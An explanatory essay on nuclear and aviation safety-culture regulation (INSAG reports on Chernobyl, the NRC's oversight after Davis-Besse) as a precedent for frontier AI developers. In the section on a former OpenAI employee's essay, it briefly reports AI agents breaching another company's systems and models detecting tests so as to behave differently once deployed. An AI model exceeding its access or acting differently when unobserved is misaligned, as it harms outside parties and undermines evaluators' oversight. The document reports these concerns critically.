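# Nuclear and aviation safety culture regulation as a precedent for AI developers

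## What safety culture regulation is and why AI developers are compared with it

Safety culture is the shared values and behaviour that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as cost or a deadline. Regulators of nuclear power and civil aviation have tried to influence it for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airlines, pilots and aircraft designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, writes safety standards for nuclear plants but generally cannot force a country to follow them. The methods used range from inspections of how managers make decisions to laws that protect people who report a mistake. In the past few years, people inside and outside the AI industry have proposed these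 methods as a model for the companies that build the most capable AI.

The nuclear and aviation industries had detailed technical rules, such as how strong a pressure vessel had to be or how much fuel an airliner had to carry, long before officials talked about culture. More rules of that kind might not have prevented three later accidents. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance into Washington and flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, without serious consequences. In April 1986, the night shift at Chernobyl,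 in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test with safety systems switched off, and the reactor exploded. The reactor had a design flaw that specialists knew about but had not explained to the operators.

In all three cases, someone had the warning, but it did not reach the people at the controls. Rules about equipment cannot fix that, because whether a warning gets through depends on whether the person who has it speaks up, whether a manager listens when listening costs money, and whether anyone outside the company hears of it. So regulators began to take an interest in attitudes and management, which they had mostly left to the companies. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's advisers named this subject "safety culture".

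### Values, speaking up and blame

People often use "safety culture" to cover several ideas that nuclear and aviation regulators keep separate. Safety culture itself concerns what an organisation prioritises. For example, a delivery firm might have a full van, an impatient customer and a tyre worn close to the legal limit. If the dispatcher holds the van back without needing permission, and no manager complains about the late parcels, the firm has a good safety culture, whatever its handbook contains.

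"Safety-conscious work environment" (SCWE) is the NRC's term for a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. In what the NRC calls a "chilled work environment", people hold back safety concerns because they fear retaliation or expect to be ignored. For example, a trainee in a restaurant kitchen may notice during the dinner rush that the meat fridge has warmed up. If the last person who held up service lost shifts over it, she will probably not tell the chef.

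Under just culture, an idea from aviation, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but does punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. For example, a pharmacist who picks up the wrong one of two near-identical boxes and reports it keeps her job, and the pharmacy moves the boxes apart, but one who fills prescriptions while drunk can expect to be punished.

These ideas overlap, and the NRC counts the freedom to raise concerns as one part of safety culture, but a company can do well on one and badly on another. If staff argue freely in meetings but managers always overrule them to meet the launch date, the company has a decent SCWE and a poor safety culture. Another company may sincerely put safety first but still fire whoever made the last error, after which its managers stop hearing about errors.

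The law can address some parts of safety culture more easily than others. Retaliation against a named worker is a specific act with a date and a culprit, so a court can deal with it. A legislature can distinguish honest error from gross negligence, though people will dispute how to classify particular cases. An organisation's values show only across thousands of small decisions, so a law that simply ordered a company to value safety would be nearly unenforceable.

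### What a regulator can do

A company that ignores a binding rule breaks the law. A regulator can also publish what it expects in a policy statement, but falling short of those expectations is not in itself a violation. A licence is permission to operate. The NRC calls a company that holds one a licensee, and can restrict or withdraw the licence. During an inspection, the regulator's own staff watch the work on site, read the records and talk to people. A penalty may be a fine or, for an individual, the loss of a personal licence such as a pilot's.

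Rules work best where an inspector can see whether a company has complied. A company required to have a written procedure for staff concerns will write one, but staff may still be afraid to use it. This is one reason the NRC put its safety culture expectations in a policy statement instead of a rule. Managers at nuclear plants still read the statement carefully and treat it as more than advice, because the NRC also controls their licence and keeps inspectors on site.

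Some of the best-known practices, such as protected reporting and peer review, depend less on a regulator's power to punish. Protected reporting shields people who report a hazard, error or concern from punishment or exposure. It matters most for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the United crew's escape in 1974. Near misses leave no wreckage, and often only the people involved know about them. In peer review, experts from other companies in the same industry inspect a company. They know where to look and have their own reasons to want it to operate safely.

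### The comparison with AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The political scientist Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses a definition of frontier AI that also requires that the models might be capable enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Unlike a reactor licensed in 1980, which is still a reactor, a model that was at the frontier two years ago no longer counts as a frontier model under either definition.

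The comparison reached a wide public on 3 October 2026, when The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he had led transparency work on the company's safety team, which is more exact than the headlines that called him a safety lead or an engineer. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, a story from the news agency AFP, cites Robinson's essay as saying that he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's document on how it assesses and handles severe risks from its models. After three and a half years, he was among the company's longest-serving employees.

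OpenAI improves its products by releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the guardrails in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays passages of Robinson's argument against this method from the news site TechCrunch. In them, Robinson grants that OpenAI has thrived this way but writes that the method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He points to a recent case in which OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He argues that frontier developers should instead run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster.

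Robinson gives two reasons not to rely on testing to catch problems first. The industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values are coarse. He also warns, as Japan Today reports, that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once in use. The second problem has no close counterpart in the hardware of the older industries, because a pressure vessel performs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

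Robinson's essay proposes both redundancy and a safety culture. Redundancy is mainly a matter of engineering, so that if one barrier fails, another holds. Culture determines whether people maintain the second barrier when a launch deadline is close. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, presents the essay as a call for regulation, but Robinson wants the debate to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies. He complains that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

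Yet he does not think the companies can manage the change alone. He writes that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance even to consider big changes, and he concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside. Together, these two positions are close to the approach nuclear and aviation regulators have been attempting, which is to use outside pressure to encourage a safety culture that rules alone cannot produce.

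Robinson is a good witness to how OpenAI works, because someone who writes the safety report for a launch sees how much time the launch leaves for safety. He is still only one witness, though, and he has left the company. He defers to others on reactors and airliners. Robinson writes, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. This is a claim about nuclear power and aviation as much as about AI, and the quoted passages give no evidence for it.

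Trial and error also has some value. Some faults appear only in use, and aviation learned a great deal from crashes. Regulators took up safety culture because of the three accidents above. The older industries added a habit of learning from near misses, before serious failures happened. Robinson's point holds best for failures so large that nobody would get a second try.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is strengthening the security of its research and testing, its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Constantin notes that OpenAI had shelved a model that failed its own safety tests that same week, which partly supports the first claim. But the reported statement does not address Robinson's complaint about who works there and how little time they have. The outside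 incentives offered that week were mild. AI executives met President Trump at the White House and committed to internal controls and outside analysts, in a pledge that Bot Mutiny, again drawing on TechCrunch, describes as non-binding. It was weaker than even a policy statement from the regulator, because the companies were stating expectations of themselves.

In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to oversee very powerful AI. In May 2024, Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), resigned, saying that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

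Scholars have made such comparisons for even longer, though much of their work compares AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four groups. Three deal largely with the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, and treaties and international institutions. Only the fourth, which is relatively new, concerns domestic safety regulation, and researchers in this group treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints. Wasil and colleagues, for example, propose that developers demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below a preset threshold, a principle that Hatz calls a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. Ortega studies how nuclear power and aviation report and investigate incidents, and suggests that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Other works propose dividing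 audits so that private firms check governance and security, while only a public body runs safety-critical tests of models.

There are serious objections in this literature to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than uranium or a cooling tower. It changes faster than institutions do, and private companies have led its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Experts also disagree about how severe AI's risks are. For safety regulation in particular, Hatz lists the opacity of the models and the possible ambiguity of the safety goal as problems. A nuclear operator knows it must prevent the release of radioactive material, but an AI developer may be unable to name the accident it is guarding against.

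Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, since it is also worth knowing if a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI because the two differ. This seems right, but it means that neither a similarity nor a difference is enough to settle whether a policy would work for AI. By Hatz's account, the works on domestic regulation are quite optimistic that AI rules can build on "proven frameworks", but how well proven those frameworks are is open to doubt. There is still more evidence here than in the history of arms control, where scholars must often reason from a single case. Many countries, plants and airlines have tried versions of these practices over decades, and some have failed publicly. Each practice therefore has to be assessed separately, by asking what made it work where it did and whether the same conditions exist in AI development.

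## The IAEA's idea of safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA's director general, coined the term "safety culture" in INSAG-1, its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG-4 defined the term in 1991, and INSAG-7 corrected INSAG-1's account of the accident in 1992.

### The test and the first explanation

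The staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They scheduled the test for 25 April 1986, just before a routine shutdown, but the grid dispatcher delayed it, and preparations resumed only late that night. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, the staff presumed the test was an electrical matter that would not affect the reactor's safety. They went ahead without the formal approval of the station's safety group.

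The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, less than a third of full power. Instead the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to only 200, and to do that they had to pull out most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. Soon after 1:23 in the morning, the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed and more of the cooling water boiled. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, more steam sped up the reaction at low power. The operators tried to shut the reactor down by hand. Soviet experts later calculated that its power reached 100 times the normal level within four seconds. By INSAG's count that year, 31 plant staff and emergency workers died. The authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

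INSAG wrote its report in the week after a meeting in Vienna where Soviet scientists presented their findings. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) reported that the Soviet account "places heavy blame on the reactor staff". INSAG found the account plausible. It attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor, and placed the root cause in the "human element". It recommended better training, more audits and a permanent awareness among staff of what any departure from procedure might do. It called for a "nuclear safety culture" to reinforce formal procedures, alongside "the necessary disciplinary measures".

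In this first use, safety culture was mostly something that operating staff had lacked. Nuclear professionals elsewhere had reason to like this explanation, because other countries had less to worry about if the causes were an odd design and a reckless crew. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how much the RBMK differed from Western reactors.

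### What INSAG changed in 1992

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) described a flaw in the control rods that the Soviet delegation had not mentioned at the Vienna meeting. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, more than a metre of water lay beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A full insertion took 18 seconds. Nearly all the rods were raised on the night of the accident, so the emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction. INSAG thought this was probably decisive, though it said nobody may ever know for certain.

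Specialists had known about the effect for more than two years. They observed it in late 1983 during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and, according to a Soviet commission whose report INSAG-7 reproduces, at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he did not. He also announced limits on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but these never came into force. INSAG attributes this inaction to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, though they did arise "in almost every detail" on the night of the test.

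INSAG also went back over the charges against the operators. Several did not hold up.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No rule forbade it, though one should have. |
| They switched off the emergency cooling. | The chief engineer had authorised this, as the rules allowed, and it did not affect the accident. Leaving it off for some 11 hours at half power still showed a poor safety culture. |
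| They blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway. |
| They left too few rods in the core. | They did break this rule, but they probably did not know the figure at the time, and nobody had made its full importance clear to them. |

INSAG still faulted the crew for changing the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was far from its planned condition and should have stopped. But it now spread the blame much more widely. It found that the design had fallen short of the Soviet Union's own safety standards, and that the regulator lacked independence and could not resist pressure for production. It concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants, and at least as deficient in design and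 regulation as in operation.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought even this version was unfair to the staff. INSAG had criticised them for letting water enter the core almost at boiling point. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) says this criticism rests on a false assumption about the water's temperature, and that he told the IAEA so in 1987. He was not neutral, but he had been right to doubt the first report.

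The revision matters for any company that designs a technology, because designers know things about it that its users cannot find out. The 1983 discovery was known within the industry. Specialists measured the effect, recorded it, proposed remedies and notified the plants. But nobody made sure that the warning led to a repair or, until the repair was ready, to a limit on use.

A frontier AI developer usually designs and runs its own models, so warnings don't have to pass from a separate designer to the operator, as they did at Chernobyl. But warnings can still get lost between the team that finds a flaw and the executives who decide on a release, or between the company and the customers who build products on its models. Judging the developer's safety culture only by the staff who monitor released models would repeat INSAG's mistake of 1986.

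### INSAG's definition and its questions

By 1991 the term was in common use, but INSAG acknowledged in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991) that there was "no consensus on the meaning". It defined safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The last phrase leaves room for judgement about how much attention each issue needs. Taken literally, the definition also implies that an organisation that neglects safety has no safety culture, rather than a bad one, but INSAG itself wrote of "deficient safety culture" the following year.

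The group described what it expected of policy, managers and individuals. Policy starts with the legislature, which sets up a regulator and gives it enough money, staff and freedom from interference. The company then declares that safety comes before production when the two conflict. It sets up an internal unit to scrutinise safety practices and report to senior management, and it employs enough people for them to work "without undue haste or pressure". David Robinson's description of colleagues too busy to consider big changes suggests that OpenAI would have trouble meeting this staffing requirement.

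In INSAG's account, managers turn policy into daily practice. They define who is responsible for what and train people to understand the consequences of mistakes as well as the steps of a procedure. They do not base rewards on output alone. They discipline staff for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not in a way that encourages them to hide errors. INSAG had moved some distance from the "disciplinary measures" of 1986 towards what aviation calls just culture.

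INSAG wanted individuals to take a rigorous and prudent approach, communicate well and, above all, have a "questioning attitude". Before starting a task, a worker should ask questions such as "Are there any unusual circumstances?" and "What can go wrong?" The Chernobyl crew could have answered the first question, because the reactor was at less than a third of the lowest power planned for the test, but they did not understand the control rods well enough to answer the second fully. To answer such questions, workers need designers to tell them how the equipment might behave.

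INSAG expected managers everywhere to read all this and reply, "But this is what we do already". So it added an appendix of more than 140 questions for judging a real organisation. Many are hard to answer with a policy document:

- "How frequently are production requirements permitted to interfere with scheduled training?"
- "Does the corporate board have expertise in nuclear plant safety?"
- "What is the attitude of managers to safety reviews and audits affecting their activities?"
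- "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?"

The best questions on INSAG's list are about specific cases. In one, INSAG asks whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion. In another, it asks what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake. INSAG's question to research organisations about an appeal route closely fits the 1983 discovery. INSAG meant the list to prompt self-examination and warned against using it as a yes-or-no checklist, so it attached no scores.

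The list, though, has 105 questions for the companies that operate plants and only eight for those that design them. INSAG published it less than two years before concluding that the designers' culture had been just as deficient. An AI developer that used the list unchanged would find many questions about supervising a shift but little about when to withdraw a design.

### From advice to requirements

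The IAEA's later guidance, *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), describes three stages in improving an organisation's safety culture. In the first, the organisation treats safety as an outside demand, a "required nuisance", and blames people who break rules. In the second, managers adopt safety as their own goal and set targets, but they respond to mistakes with more controls and retraining, and cannot understand why results stop improving. In the third, everyone looks for improvements, managers treat a mistake as information about how the work is organised, and the organisation tries to foresee problems.

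The IAEA described the three stages tentatively. It said that they "seem to emerge" from experience, that one company can show signs of all three at once, and that nobody can predict how long progress will take. It also warned that national culture can help or hinder. Where people defer strongly to authority, they may follow rules strictly, which is useful, but a junior worker may then be reluctant to stop the job when something unexpected happens.

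In the IAEA's 2002 report *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (INSAG-15), INSAG warned that a company must not neglect the early work on its way to the advanced stage, because good safety performance first requires sound engineering and compliance with rules. This is a difficulty for any young industry that hopes culture will substitute for rules it does not yet have.

INSAG-15 is otherwise a practical document. It covers commitment from the top, procedures, cautious decisions, reporting, challenging unsafe acts, and learning, with test questions for each. Some could easily be put to any company. If managers have a safety vision, "can staff remember and relate to the key points?" Have staff begun to work around the procedures, perhaps with their managers' tacit approval? In its question on reporting, INSAG-15 says that near misses usually outnumber events with real consequences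 by at least ten to one, so if a plant's staff report few near misses, some people are probably keeping quiet.

INSAG supported punishment in cases such as the deliberate breach of a procedure that is "known to be workable, intelligible and correct". That condition protects workers whose managers gave them bad instructions. INSAG also asked regulators not to overreact when better reporting increases the number of reported failures, since people will soon report less if regulators punish them for being candid.

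The same report describes how safety declines at a good plant. Success leads to overconfidence, then to complacency as small events begin to occur. Managers then enter a phase of denial, in which they dismiss critical audits as invalid. Potentially severe events follow, but internal critics are afraid to speak. Finally, safety collapses in a way that is obvious to everyone, and the managers usually lose their jobs. INSAG wanted companies to recognise the decline no later than the early part of the denial phase.

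INSAG-15 says that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated", but the IAEA has still written it into its standards. Rzentkowski (2016), an IAEA presentation, sets out the levels of these standards: fundamental principles at the top, then requirements worded with "shall", then guides worded with "should". The INSAG reports are expert advice and fall outside this hierarchy. The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2, is at the requirements level. According to the agency's summary, an organisation's management system "will ensure the fostering of a strong safety culture", the regular assessment of performance and the use of lessons from experience. The duty therefore applies directly to the management system, which an inspector can examine, and only indirectly to what people value.

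Despite the wording, each country may choose whether to adopt the standards. According to the front matter of INSAG-15, they bind only the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty that binds its parties, but the passage the IAEA quotes from it expresses only a desire "to promote an effective nuclear safety culture". These texts therefore affect a plant manager through a national regulator. In Britain, as Sugden describes, the nuclear regulator looks to the IAEA's expectations on culture and can use anything from influence and advice to enforcement. The NRC's policy statement lists nine traits of a healthy safety culture.

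### The objection that the concept is vague

Scholars have complained for decades that safety culture is hard to define. In 1998 the psychologists Sue Cox and Rhona Flin asked in the title of an article whether it was a philosopher's stone or a man of straw. The IAEA still has trouble with the terminology. In comments on a draft safety guide from the IAEA (2025), a reviewer pointed out that the standards use both "safety culture" and "culture for safety" while the agency's glossary defines only the former. The reviewer asked for a clarification, but the agency rejected the proposal.

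The vagueness of "safety culture" does most harm after an accident, when investigators can find signs of a weak one in almost anything. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators had permission to switch off the emergency cooling, and doing so did not contribute to the explosion, yet INSAG counted the long delay in restoring it as a sign that safety culture was absent. INSAG may have been right, but in 1986 the IAEA's experts had also described the fourth reactor as the most successful of its type, after three years of good operation. An inspector who judged the plant by its output the month before the accident might have concluded that its safety culture was excellent.

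The sociologist Susan Silbey made a related objection in 2009. She argued that offering culture as both the cause of disasters and the cure obscures conflicts of interest and differences in power inside an organisation. INSAG-1 illustrates her point, because it attributed the accident to the people in the control room and relied on the account of a delegation from the state that had designed the reactor.

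INSAG-4 answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that attitudes are intangible but have visible results, and its questions are meant to help assessors look for those results before anything goes wrong. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can observe a culture, but it does not show that plants that do better on the questions have fewer accidents, which is a matter for research on culture assessments. The concept was used to blame the operators in 1986, but by 1992 INSAG was using it to criticise designers, regulators and the government behind them.

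Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture at MIT who worked on safety with power companies, agreed with much of the criticism and tried to make the idea more exact. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, Schein (2014) writes that people have defined the term to suit their own goals and caused a lot of confusion. He describes culture as having three layers. The surface is the behaviour and climate that a visitor notices, the middle layer is the values that people profess, and the core is the shared assumptions that a group learned by solving its past problems and now takes for granted. For example, an American company may praise teamwork while paying bonuses only to individuals, because its people tacitly assume that only an individual can be held accountable.

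Schein doubted that most surveys reach this core, and preferred to interview groups. One of his colleagues asks workers to name some important rules, then whether it is ever all right to break one, and then why. In one New York case, crews working in manholes on hot days had taken off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. The workers thought they were doing the job properly, though an investigator might have blamed a poor attitude.

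Schein also questioned whether a whole company has one safety culture. He distinguished executives, who watch the finances, designers, who want to engineer human error out of the system, and operators, who cope with surprises, and said each group has its own assumptions about safety. This fits Chernobyl better than a general lack of safety culture does. The designers relied on operators to keep enough rods in the core. The operators thought the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that their emergency shutdown depended on it. Neither assumption was reckless in itself, and an investigator could have discovered both by asking.

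This precision makes the concept harder to transfer. Schein concluded that "there is no ideal safety culture" and that a programme that works in the nuclear industry might fail in an airline. The IAEA, however, has a harmonised model of desirable behaviours that it considers relevant to facilities other than nuclear power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. If Schein is right, an AI developer would learn less from such a model than from asking its own executives, researchers and engineers which safety rules they think it is all right to break, and why.

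## How the US nuclear regulator oversees safety culture

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the core. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the boric acid that this type of reactor uses in its water had eaten away more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and the lining had bulged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant and considered it a good performer. Much of what the agency now does about safety culture began in response to this near miss.

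### Davis-Besse and the changes of 2006

The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had plenty of warning. Its staff saw boric acid on the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and by 2000 it was rust-coloured. They cleaned off some of the deposits and restarted the reactor. From 1999, fine rust kept clogging air filters in the containment building, so staff changed the filters more often. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings around the lid so that people could inspect and clean it properly, but managers kept postponing the work.

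In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in similar nozzles at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring, because an extra shutdown would cost money. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had decided this largely to limit the company's costs. FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing only the minimum the rules required. In 2006 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and it paid $28 million.

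NRC inspectors knew about some of the symptoms, including the clogged filters, but did not connect them with the lid. The plant had good ratings, which were based on equipment, events and rule violations, so inspectors had less reason to look at it closely. Little in the system prompted them to ask why the company kept tolerating small problems.

According to the NRC's web page *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, the lessons of Davis-Besse led the agency to revise its Reactor Oversight Process, the system it has used since 2000 to inspect and grade operating reactors. The revision was meant to help inspectors detect weaknesses in safety culture. The rules for grading plants are in a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). According to the chapter's revision history and notes, the main change came in June 2006 and introduced the practice of asking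 troubled plants for a safety culture assessment.

### An expectation instead of a rule

The NRC published expectations about conduct at nuclear sites in 1989, after an incident at the Peach Bottom plant, and again in 1996, after managers at the Millstone plant retaliated against whistleblowers. In 2008 the Commission, the agency's governing body, told its staff to write a broader policy, partly because of concerns about security. The NRC had ordered tighter protection of nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, but guards at one plant were later found asleep in their ready room during a shift.

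The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from a shared commitment by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals". Unlike INSAG's definition of 1991, this one makes the conflict with other goals explicit. Nine traits fill it out:

- Leaders show a commitment to safety in their decisions and behaviour.
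- People identify problems promptly, evaluate them fully and correct them according to their significance.
- Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety.
- The organisation plans and controls its work so that safety is maintained.
- It looks for opportunities to learn about safety.
- Staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.
- Communication keeps its focus on safety.
- Trust and respect run through the organisation.
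- People avoid complacency and keep questioning the conditions around them.

Representatives of power plants, hospitals, other users of radioactive material and the public agreed on the first eight traits at a workshop in February 2010. NRC staff also wanted a trait that addressed complacency, and they added it as the ninth after a study by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, found that plant workers strongly supported it.

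The statement covers everyone who holds or applies for an NRC licence or similar approval, and companies that supply safety-related components. This includes a hospital that treats cancer with radioactive sources as well as a utility with six reactors, but the statement is not binding on any of them. The NRC wrote that it "will not monitor or trend values", leaving that to each organisation, and that the traits were not developed for use in inspections.

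Lochbaum (2014), who followed nuclear safety for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized this approach in *NRC and Safety Culture*. He wrote that the NRC had called a positive safety culture important for public safety but had not required anyone to have one, so having none of the traits was "as acceptable to the NRC as having all NINE". He also questioned the agency's own culture. Through a freedom of information request, he had obtained a report on a focus group at the NRC's regional office in Texas, where staff described managers who revealed the names of people who had complained to them about a supervisor. One participant said there was an unwritten policy against refusing to sign off on a document. A focus group in one office cannot represent the whole agency, but its staff are supposed to notice when plant workers are afraid to speak up.

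Some commenters on the drafts had made the same complaint about enforcement. The NRC replied that the organisations it regulates differ widely and that some would find the policy harder to put into practice than others. It said a policy statement was "a more effective way to engage stakeholders" than a rule, but kept the option of writing a rule later. It also suggested that companies begin by looking for unspoken goals that compete with safety and for bonuses that could discourage safe decisions. An AI developer that rewards staff for launches could look for these problems without waiting for a regulator.

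Lochbaum was right about the policy statement taken alone. But the statement also says that the NRC can track organisations' performance, which "may serve as an indicator" of problems in their culture. The NRC does this at power reactors through its inspections.

### From a finding to a culture assessment

When an inspector discovers that a licensee has fallen short of a requirement or standard, and the problem is more than minor, the NRC records a finding. It colour-codes each finding by safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. Performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, also get colours.

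Inspectors also identify the kind of behaviour that contributed to the finding. Until May 2026 they did this by choosing a cross-cutting aspect from a list of 23, which covered weaknesses such as complacency or a failure to follow procedures. The NRC calls these aspects "cross-cutting" because the same weakness can affect the maintenance crew, the control room and the security force. Inspectors now choose only from the three areas that grouped those aspects: human performance, problem identification and resolution, and the safety-conscious work environment.

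Twice a year, the NRC counts the labelled findings at each site over the previous 12 months. Twenty findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, make a "cross-cutting theme". For the work environment, a single finding over 18 months is enough if it affected more than one person. A formal NRC letter about a chilled work environment or a serious enforcement action over discrimination is also enough. The agency puts the theme in its public assessment letter to the licensee. If the same theme appears in three letters in a row, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue". For work environment themes, it normally waits for the fourth letter because these problems take longer to correct.

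A cross-cutting issue is a formal statement of concern and carries no fine. The NRC sets conditions for closing it and follows up with inspections. If the issue appears in a second letter, the NRC may ask the licensee for a safety culture assessment. If the issue still persists and other options have failed, senior NRC officials may meet the licensee's board of directors.

A plant with serious findings can reach a culture assessment much faster. The NRC places every plant in one of five columns of its Action Matrix, a table that links performance to the agency's response.

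| Column | What puts a plant there | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Ordinary inspection only |
| 2 | Other White results | The licensee analyses the causes, with no specific review of culture |
| 3 | One Yellow result | The licensee is expected to examine whether its culture contributed. If it misses a cultural cause that NRC inspectors find, the NRC may request an independent assessment. |
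| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The NRC expects an assessment by a third party and examines the culture itself |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | The same as Column 4, and the NRC orders the plant to shut down |

Staff from another plant owned by the same company can carry out an "independent" assessment if they have no responsibility for the areas they examine, but a "third-party" assessment requires a team from outside the company.

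The manual directs NRC staff, so the table shows only what licensees are expected to do. The NRC has more discretion over whether to request an assessment in Column 3 than over whether to do its own in Column 4. In Column 4, its staff may rely on the third party's results if they have checked the methods and the work. Otherwise, they need approval from the agency's top manager to skip the assessment. A licensee in Column 4 would find it hard to refuse an assessment, because its executives are expected to meet the Commission, normally within six months, and the plant stays in the column until the licensee has made the improvements it promised in writing. The NRC can also order a shutdown at any point.

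Suppose that in February 2027 a technician at a plant with few earlier findings skips a step in a procedure, which leaves a backup cooling pump unable to start. An inspector notices. A second pump was available, so the NRC rates the finding Green and labels it "human performance". For now, the licensee only has to fix the problem. More findings of the same kind follow, with the twentieth in November, and the NRC reports a theme in its annual letter of March 2028. The count stays above 20, so the NRC reports the theme again in its September 2028 letter, and by then it is considering whether the licensee's remedies work. In March 2029 it opens a cross-cutting issue. If the issue is still open in September 2029, the NRC may ask for a culture assessment, more than two and a half years after the technician skipped the step.

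If the same fault had seriously weakened the plant's defences, the NRC could have rated it Yellow. The licensee would then have had to consider its safety culture straight away, and a second Yellow finding before the first was closed would have brought in a third party. This faster route begins only after something significant has gone wrong, whereas the slower route is meant to detect a weak culture before it leads to a serious event.

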